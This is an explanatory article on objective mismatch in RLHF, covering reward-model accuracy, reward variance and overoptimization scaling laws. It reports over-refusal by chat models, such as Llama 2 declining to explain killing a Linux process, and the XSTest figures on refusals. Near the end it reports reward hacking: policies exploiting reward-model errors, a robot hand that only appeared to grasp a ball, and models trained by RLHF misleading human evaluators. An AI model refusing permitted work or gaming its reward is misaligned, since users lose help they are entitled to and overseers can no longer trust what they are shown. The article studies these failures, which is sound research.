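# Objective mismatch in reinforcement learning from human feedback

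## What objective mismatch means and where the idea came from

Objective mismatch means optimizing one objective in the unproven hope that a second will improve with it. The term comes from robot control. In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers fit a model of human preferences, train a language model to score well with it, and then judge the result by other means. Lambert and Calandra argue that these steps have different objectives, and that developers too readily assume that progress on one means progress on the others.

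One of their examples is a refusal. In 2023, a user asked the chat version of Llama 2, Meta's language model, how to kill a Linux process, which means to stop a running program. The model replied that it could not advise on how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". It then recommended some tools for looking into the process, including the command `kill`. People at the time attributed such answers to "too much RLHF". Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints the whole exchange.

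Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured these refusals in *XSTest* by giving several chat models 250 harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% and partly refused another 21.6%. Full refusals fell to 14% when the researchers removed Meta's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. More than half of the full refusals therefore depended on text that Meta could delete without retraining the model, which makes them weak evidence for a claim about training objectives. Lambert has since qualified the claim too. In the textbook, Lambert calls it inaccurate to blame the training method, since the developers' own data guidelines set the balance between safety and everything else. In *Lecture 9* of a 2026 course, Lambert adds that the complaint faded very fast. If Meta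 asked its annotators to favor caution, a cautious model was roughly what it wanted from the training.

### How RLHF works, step by step

The process starts from a language model that can already follow instructions to some degree. Annotators read a prompt with two responses to it and pick the better one, usually with detailed guidance on what to prefer. From these comparisons the developer trains a reward model, which is typically a language model with an extra output that gives a response a single score. Training lowers the following loss for each pair, where r is the score and log is the natural logarithm:

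`loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))`

The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers one item to the other:

`P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))`

The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a 2 and the rejected response a 1. The probability of preference is then 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to another. Scores of 102 and 101, for example, would give the same loss as 2 and 1.

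*The Alignment Ceiling* prints this formula with its sign reversed. Its Equation 1 subtracts the rejected score from the chosen score, which gives the correctly ordered pair a loss of 1.31 and the wrongly ordered pair a loss of 0.31. Minimizing it would produce a reward model that favors the responses people disliked. This is a misprint, and none of the paper's arguments depend on it. The sign is correct in Lambert's textbook and in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which Lambert and Calandra cite for the loss.

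Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy doesn't measure the gap between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1.99 count as much as scores of 2 and 1.

Next comes the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy, because it is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score freely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, states the standard objective as the average of the reward minus a penalty:

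`r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)`

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging.

The same survey gives the exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). If two responses start out equally likely and again have scores of 2 and 1, the trained policy should write the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. Yet by the reward model's estimate, people would prefer the lower-scoring response 27% of the time. Policy training can thus turn a mild and uncertain preference into near certainty, even if the reward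 model has no errors.

In practice, nobody can compute that solution directly because there are too many possible responses. Early systems mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small, limited steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, attributes PPO's early dominance to this control over how far the policy drifts. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative that leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

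The last step is downstream evaluation, in which developers test the finished policy. They may run standard benchmarks, ask people to compare its answers with another model's, or have another language model grade them. None of these tests appears in the reward-model loss or in the policy's objective. Developers end up with a reward-model accuracy, a reward score and an evaluation result, but no equation that connects the three.

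### The control experiments of 2020

Lambert and Calandra had already encountered this structure in robotics. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) studied systems that learn to control a machine by first learning to predict how it behaves. Such a system fits a dynamics model, which predicts the machine's next state from its present state and an action. A planner then uses these predictions to search for the actions that should earn the most reward. Training the dynamics model maximizes likelihood, the probability the model assigned to what actually happened next, and takes no account of the reward that the planner maximizes.

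Engineers inherited this split between modeling and control from system identification, an older practice in which they first fit a model of a machine and then design its controller. That works if data are practically unlimited and cover every state the machine can be in. Model-based reinforcement learning is meant to work with little data, and most of the data collected come from states along the route to one goal. A dynamics model can therefore be accurate on average but wrong in the few states that determine whether the task succeeds.

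To see how much this matters, Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 dynamics models for cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. They plotted each model's likelihood against the reward its controller earned, averaged over ten trials. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert runs. The relation was weaker on data the learning system had gathered itself, and they found no clear trend on data spread over the whole range of states. They also re-tested cartpole controllers after each round of model training, and found that reward peaked at a very different point in training from where prediction error on held-out data was lowest.

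They also built a bad model on purpose. They took a cartpole dynamics model whose controller earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and adjusted only its last layer, roughly 1% of its parameters. They used a search procedure to find changes that lowered the reward, with a heavy penalty for any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials while the likelihood rose slightly. The two models' planned actions looked similar except for a peak at one moment in the run.

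This shows that a model can predict slightly better and control far worse. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the search was designed to find one. The scatter across thousands of ordinarily trained models is better evidence of how often this happens, though it comes from two simulated tasks and one family of algorithms.

Lambert and colleagues tried a partial fix by giving more weight in training to states near the best known path. Cartpole controllers then learned from less data. But the method requires knowing the best path in advance, and in most problems the goal is to find that path.

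Roboticists still use the idea. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) studied simulated humans that robots train with in highway driving and object handovers. Researchers normally judge these simulations by how closely they resemble recorded human behavior. Jiang and colleagues found that the usual measures of resemblance did not consistently predict how well the trained robots performed. Even when they knew the exact behavior a robot would face in testing, training it against different behavior sometimes produced a better robot.

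### From robot control to language models

Parts of the argument about RLHF were already public by the summer of 2023. In an invited talk at a machine learning conference, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Lambert covered the talk in his newsletter, Interconnects, in a post called *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, which described a mismatch between objectives inside the optimization process. An earlier Interconnects post, *Llama 2 follow-up*, had explained more concretely why a model might get too much RLHF. Developers treated rising reward as their main measure of progress. Their reward models agreed with held-out human choices only 65 to 75% of the time, and they had few good tests to run during training. Lambert's own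 team was trying to run chat benchmarks after every pass of reinforcement learning. Lambert and Calandra posted their paper that October and revised it in February 2024.

Moving from robots to language changes the problem in two ways. Control had two parts to reconcile, the dynamics model and the controller, while RLHF has three: reward-model training, policy training and evaluation. More importantly, RLHF has no true reward from an environment. When a cartpole controller fails, the pole falls over, and the experimenter can measure the real reward regardless of what the dynamics model predicted. That is how Lambert and colleagues found a drop from 176 to 98. A chat model's reward comes from another learned model, trained on a fixed set of comparisons that may not resemble what users ask for. The evaluations that might expose an error are also proxies for user benefit.

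Lambert and Calandra name three causes. Reinforcement learning engineers assume that a model is improving as long as its reward goes up. They also assume that a trained reward model is a suitable target for optimization. The third cause is that the available evaluations cover only part of what people do with chat models. As a result, developers assume that the current policy's reward score correlates with its downstream performance, which nobody has proved. Lambert and Calandra concede that ordinary language-model training also has a mismatch, since it optimizes the prediction of single tokens (words or fragments of words) while evaluators look at whole answers. But they see less danger there, because people treat the reward in RLHF as a direct indicator of quality and don't treat prediction loss that way.

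They then take the three parts in pairs. Between reward-model training and policy training, they worry that developers choose reward models that are easy to optimize, with scores that climb smoothly, when the useful ones are those whose scores correlate with downstream results. Teams that use extra computing power to search for "stable" runs with rising reward make a mismatch more likely. Reward overoptimization, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model, also arises between these two parts.

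The problem between reward-model training and evaluation is that developers train for agreement with held-out comparisons, which often tops out at 60 to 75%. Lambert and Calandra doubt that agreement could ever reach 100%, because a single score has to summarize so much. They want to know where the remaining disagreement comes from and ask for tests of reward models that go beyond accuracy.

They think the link between policy training and evaluation contributes least to the mismatch, though a mismatch is easiest to see there, by plotting the reward and the evaluation results over a training run and checking whether they diverge. They do not explicitly rank the other two links against each other, but they call matching the reward signal to the intended use "central to solving the objective mismatch issue". Ranking the link between training and evaluation last makes sense if the plot shows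 a symptom whose causes lie in the reward model. Otherwise the ranking seems odd, since they define the mismatch as a false belief about reward scores and downstream results, which is what the plot would test.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper that supports these claims with argument rather than new experiments, and its picture of reward and evaluation drifting apart is a sketch. Lambert and Calandra link the mismatch to refusals, long-windedness and hedging, and they predict that solving it would end the need for tricks such as telling a model to think step by step. An idea this broad is hard to test as a whole, and the individual links would be easier to test. They also don't define the "ceiling", a word that appears only in the title. If it means a limit on how good RLHF can get, they don't say where the limit lies or how anyone would recognize it. They conclude, more mildly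 than the title suggests, that the existing objective works well enough to deserve heavy investment and that the mismatches may come from the lack of any formal objective for human preferences.

Lambert later restates the idea more narrowly in *Lecture 8* of the 2026 course, which compares the control problem with the RLHF problem. Engineers train a dynamics model for prediction but use it for control, and they train a reward model to classify preferences but use it to improve a policy. Lambert calls the second case "the same mismatch, one level up" and describes reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy". The next lecture explains that the reward model is a learned approximation of the preference data, which capture only part of what people want.

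## Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true values to the user (their gold rewards) are 1, 0.6 and 0. Training instead optimizes a reward model's score, called the proxy reward. One reward model ranks the responses B, A, C, and another ranks them A, C, B. Both rank two of the three pairs correctly, so they are equally accurate. But a fully optimized policy always writes the response its reward model ranks highest, so it earns a gold reward of 0.6 with the first model and 1 with the second.

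Very light optimization reverses the result. Suppose the policy writes each response a third of the time and the developer uses best-of-n sampling with n = 2. The top-ranked response then comes out 5/9 of the time, the middle one 3/9 and the bottom one 1/9. The average gold rewards are:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of 2 | Full optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 3 of 3 | 0.76 | 1 |
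| Swaps A and B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Swaps B and C | 2 of 3 | 0.62 | 1 |

With three draws instead of two, swapping B and C is already the less harmful mistake (0.73 against 0.68). How much harm an error does depends on where it falls in the ranking and how hard the developer optimizes, and accuracy doesn't measure either.

Since Lambert and Calandra's paper, several groups have measured the two links that start from the reward model. Some score the trained policy with a gold reward, which in practice is another reward model because human judgments cost too much. Others test it on ordinary benchmarks.

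### How well accuracy predicts the result

In an early test, reported in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 gold-proxy pairs. The prompts came from RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, which measures accuracy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

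To compare policies, Wen and colleagues defined a "normalised drop ratio", where J is the average gold reward of a policy:

`ratio = (J(trained on proxy) − J(start)) / (J(trained on gold) − J(start))`

If the starting policy earns 2, training on the gold reward lifts it to 4 and training on the proxy lifts it to 3.5, the ratio is 0.75. A higher value is better, despite the name. (The sentence below the formula in the paper swaps the two trained policies, but an earlier definition has them the right way round.)

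The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that both put the reward models in the same order. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, which seems to understate a correlation of 0.75. They also found that reward models with similar accuracy often produced policies with quite different ratios, which is stronger evidence against accuracy as a predictor of policy quality. Random label flips are also a mild kind of error. Real reward models tend to err systematically, such as by favoring long answers, and a policy can learn to exploit that.

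Wen and colleagues also checked which comparisons were most informative. For best-of-n, accuracy best predicted policy performance when the test compared middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, which optimizes harder, accuracy was most predictive when the test compared the best responses with middling ones. The A, B, C example shows the same pattern. The correlation for PPO also weakened as they rewrote a larger share of the test prompts.

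Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), again including Lambert, built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and tested it at a larger scale. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most domains, a reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25% rather than 50%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

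The benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on seven downstream tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions.

The results with PPO were different. Each of 17 reward models was used to train the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Reward models with poor benchmark scores produced poor policies, but the decent ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced policies that averaged near 60.3. That was the score of a model trained on the same preferences by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

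Some reward models with top benchmark scores fell well below that plateau, and these came from a different model lineage than the policy. Even a reward model built on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 counted as a mismatch, although that model and Tulu 3 8B share a base model. There was also a smaller drop when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than download the finished reward model.

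Malik and colleagues argue that accuracy is a prerequisite for good training but is not sufficient. Their data fit this claim at the low end, where bad reward models gave worse policies. In the middle, the plateau fits better with the view that accuracy stops mattering once it is moderate. Ivison and colleagues had reported something similar in 2024, when reward models with different benchmark accuracy did about equally well in PPO. But the plateau is partly an artifact, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which would hide cases where a policy improved and then got worse. A more accurate reward model might let a developer train longer before the policy gets worse, and this experiment could not detect that benefit.

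### Accurate but too flat to learn from

Best-of-n and PPO differ partly because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also uses their size. PPO is a policy-gradient method, so it raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the difference. Suppose a reward model with perfect accuracy gives responses A, B and C scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. All three scores are so close to the average that the policy barely changes.

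Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. It concerns reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the responses that a given policy is likely to write to a prompt:

`variance = ½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′))²`

Here y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy. The theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, and this bound is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound grows tenfold. The same bound holds for the gold reward, since a policy that hardly changes can't improve much by any measure. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues proved that the gradient also stays small for a long time. Their proof assumes exact gradients and very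 small training steps.

Another theorem shows that accuracy alone does not guarantee fast progress. It assumes a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response. For any starting policy of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate reward model gives one good response a high score and ranks all the others wrongly, with scores near zero. This reward model is contrived, and the theorem does not show that real ones resemble it. The result also does not carry over to best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

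In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a small language model, Pythia 2.8B, as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They made a sixth by dividing the gold reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which leaves every ranking intact and so keeps accuracy perfect. Yet this sixth model raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate ones, whose accuracy on the policy's own responses was 59 to 66%. Over roughly the first full pass through the training prompts, one imperfect reward model even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself did. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall.

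After half a pass through the prompts, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. These correlations come from six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. In three repetitions with a smaller policy, different starting data or a different gold reward, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than either alone.

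Variance depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100 without adding any information about which responses are better. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on the same scale before training, using the spread of scores over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. The models still differed in how much their scores varied between responses to the same prompt, because most of a model's spread can come from differences between prompts.

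Razin and colleagues also tried a second scheme that evens out the average spread within prompts. The correlation between the original variance and the rise in proxy reward hardly changed, at 0.94 in both cases. The correlation with the gold reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28, below the 0.42 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. Normalization thus preserves the effect on learning speed but weakens the case that variance predicts a better policy. GRPO, a newer policy-gradient method, normally goes further and rescales the scores separately for each prompt, which should undo most of the flattening in the sixth reward model. They did not run that test with GRPO.

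Variance also depends on the policy, since it covers only the responses that the policy is likely to write. A reward model that works well for one policy can therefore fail with another. Razin and colleagues checked this with four public reward models. Their own fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B gained most from a reward model with a RewardBench score of 74.5, ahead of two that scored 88.4 and 90.9. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model gained most from the one that scored 90.9. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but because its accuracy was low, little of this increase carried over to the gold reward.

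### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Newer reward models often write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of these generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on three benchmarks, with scores of 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2, for example. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train Qwen3-8B with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on downstream tests, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

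They attribute the difference to spurious correctness, their term for a correct verdict backed by a bad reason. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One response is sympathetic and lists its advice in bullet points, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic response, but cites the bulleted list as its reason. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists rather than to be kind. On the three benchmarks, 37 to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 20 to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

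Standard training rewards the reward model for every correct verdict, while the proposed fix, R-Align, also requires another language model to find that its reasoning matches the reference. Standard training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on one benchmark from 74.1 to 75.5%, but it also raised spurious correctness from 40 to 47%. R-Align instead raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered spurious correctness to 29%. The policy's average downstream score rose from 53.9 to 59.4 with the standard reward model and to 61.7 with the R-Align one.

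Lai and colleagues also report that accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy results, while a score that counts a verdict only if its reasoning matches a reference explanation had one of 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this gap comes from the collapsed run. Over the six other reward models whose policy results they list, the published figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still does better, but accuracy looks much more useful than it does with the collapsed run included. The evaluation is also partly circular, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, judged whether other models' reasoning matched them, and had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of all the models tested. A check against human judges showed good agreement but covered only 53 cases.

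### Errors that do no harm

All of these measures count every wrong ranking as a fault. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some wrong scores don't affect training and others speed it up. In the simplest version of their theory, the push a response receives is its current probability times the gap between its score and the policy's average score. An error on a response the policy almost never writes is therefore harmless, because the push is tiny either way. An error is also usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the average, because the policy still moves away from that response.

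The helpful errors are in the rewards for mediocre responses. In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and all other responses have a reward of −1. The average reward is then 0, so the push toward each response is its probability times its reward. This is 0.05 for the best response and 0.4 for the mediocre one, eight times as much. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response, where its answers all score alike and learning stalls for the same reason as in the work of Razin and colleagues.

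Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1. The average drops to −0.9, so the best response gets a push of 0.095 and the mediocre one gets −0.05. The policy then moves directly toward the best response. In the A, B, C example, the reward model that swaps B and C makes this kind of error.

A drawback of the trick is that the policy can learn from the best response only if it sometimes writes that response. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once, one much easier than the other. The policy learned only the easier one when each constraint earned half credit. When it got credit only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

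Shang and colleagues used the theory to build a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average. They tested it on four policies, each trained with 13 reward models. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rank correlation with the rise in gold reward was −0.11 for ordinary accuracy and about 0.40 for harm-aware accuracy. For Llama 3.2 3B, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.29. The correlation hardly changed for the other two policies, and for one of those it stayed negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 questions was an even worse predictor than accuracy on the prompts used in training. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that predicting which reward model will work remains an open problem.

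These correlations are much lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, and the choice of reward models probably explains part of the gap. Wen and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of their reward models by flipping labels. The 13 public reward models all had accuracies between 78 and 86% on the training prompts, which left little variation in accuracy to correlate with policy performance. This fits the plateau in the RewardBench 2 experiments. However, the lineage effect from those experiments did not reappear. Reward models built on Qwen raised the gold reward of Llama policies about as much as Llama-based reward models from the same developer did.

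The largest failure in these experiments came from the reward model InternLM2-1.8B, whose accuracy was 83%, about the same as that of a Qwen-based one. Llama 3.2 1B beat its earlier version in 70% of comparisons judged by a GPT model after training with the Qwen-based reward model, but in 0.9% after training with InternLM2. Yet when the policy was OLMo 2 1B, InternLM2 produced the largest rise in gold reward of all 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy, which takes the policy into account, was 85% for InternLM2 with both policies.

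## How a rising reward score can hide a worse model

Most of those experiments compared policies after a fixed amount of training or at their best checkpoint. A developer who keeps training can reach a point where the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward falls, which is called reward overoptimization. Researchers had often seen this, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure it carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

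### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. The gold reward typically rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward peaked higher with larger proxies. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance.

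Two formulas fit the gold reward well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

`best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)`

`reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)`

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization pulls it back. Their values depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each n corresponds to a known d. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula gives:

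| Responses drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. Sixteen samples give nearly 80% of that gain, and the decline after the peak is slow.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different functional forms, not by deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it by predicting the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0 and probably fails close to the starting policy.

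PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. In these experiments, the usual KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would, but did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

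It is tempting to blame the fall on noise in the reward model. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then, on average, be 1 point above average in gold reward. In general, the gold reward gets this share of any rise in the proxy:

`variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)`

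Noise therefore shrinks the gain, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold reward. This result holds for normal noise and approximately for small, bounded noise. It does not hold for noise with rare, enormous errors, because the highest proxy scores would then come mostly from those errors.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization pushes the policy toward responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. The policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but the researchers did not isolate the cause in an experiment.

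Their gold reward was a language model from the same family as the proxies, so the two may share errors that people don't make. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the textbook, reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that used human preferences. They split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

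### A ceiling set by the preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for the best gain that a given amount of data can support. In their simplified model, each possible response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons and can move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. The average gold reward can then rise by no more than this:

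`gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))`

Roughly, the attainable gain grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

The limit set by K applies even if the developer knows every gold reward exactly. The starting policy chooses responses without regard to their rewards, so those rewards follow the normal distribution. A standard inequality from information theory caps the gain from a move of size K at K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. Setting t to √(2K)/σ gives the lowest cap, σ√(2K).

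The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since the rewards are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other response, and its expected reward is just the average. At best, the policy can pick the top response among those in the data that suit the prompt, of which there are at most 2pM on average. The highest of N independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, which gives the limit. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of settling for an average response.)

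Aouad and colleagues also proved that a developer can come close to this bound, for example by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which yields a full ranking. When K and M are large, the gain from using that ranking is within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

If p = 1 and K is large enough not to affect the limit, the limit is 3.90σ with 1,000 comparisons and 5.39σ with 1,000,000. A thousand times as much data raises it by only about 38%. With 1,000 comparisons, increasing the KL budget beyond 7.6 does not raise the limit.

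This gives "alignment ceiling" one precise meaning, which Lambert and Calandra's paper did not supply. A fixed set of comparisons limits how much a developer can improve on the starting policy, however hard they optimize. But the theorem assumes that rewards are independent. Real reward models generalize from the responses in their training data to similar ones, so the real ceiling could be higher. The theorem also doesn't predict that the gold reward will fall. The proof that the bound is nearly reachable uses an ideal reward model, whose score is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. Optimizing that score never lowers the average gold reward, so overoptimization requires a worse reward model.

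To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies without label noise, √(log M) fit better by a small but statistically significant margin.

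The experiment therefore supports the claim that adding data improves results very slowly, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula. It used no human labels and trained no policies. Aouad and colleagues also chose the best n using the gold reward, which a developer can't do in practice.

### Is mismatch just Goodhart's law?

Overoptimization is one result of objective mismatch, and the two are easy to confuse. Lambert's chapter describes overoptimization as a case where the training metric "ends up being mismatched from the final evaluations of interest", which is nearly a definition of mismatch. But mismatch also covers failures in which gold reward doesn't rise and then fall. When Razin and colleagues flattened the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model, the policy simply learned slowly. A policy can also lose an ability that the preference data never covered, or get worse in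 a way that no evaluation measures.

One could argue that this is just Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues treat overoptimization as an instance of the law, and Lambert uses it to explain the problem with RLHF's proxy objective.

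Goodhart's law explains overoptimization, but it fits the other failures less well because it describes a measure that worked until someone made it a target. In the 2020 robot-control experiments, likelihood had no clear relation to reward on widely spread data, so there was no relationship to break down. The flattened reward model also kept its accuracy.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyzes another case that the law doesn't describe well. If two responses tie for the highest reward, a tiny change in the reward can switch the best policy entirely from one to the other. The switch barely affects the reward earned, but the two responses may differ in tone or honesty, which users care about. Xu proves that adding a bonus for randomness to the objective removes these jumps, though the policy then earns somewhat less reward. The KL penalty in RLHF should have a similar effect, since it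 makes the policy's probabilities change smoothly with the scores.

Objective mismatch is a broader idea than Goodhart's law, but its breadth isn't entirely a strength. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Lambert and Calandra did not make a numerical prediction that could have turned out wrong. The broader term is useful mainly as a reminder to check things that Goodhart's law leaves out, such as whether a policy can learn from a reward model at all.

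### When people approve of wrong answers

In the experiments with gold reward models, the gold reward was right by definition, whereas human judges can be wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They acknowledge that their setup leaves out this gap between what people approve of and what they want.

The gap affects evaluation too, since the people who test a finished policy can fall for the same tricks as those who supplied the training data. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect, which they called unintended sophistry. (This is not the Wen who led the reward-model accuracy tests.) They used two tasks with known right answers to compare human approval with correctness.

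In one task, a policy built on Llama 2 7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with PPO against either a general reward model, based on preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena, or a task-specific one, based on human ratings of arguments. In the other task, a policy wrote programs and earned a reward when they passed their two easiest tests. This reward imitated human reviewers, who mostly wrote a few simple tests in a pilot study.

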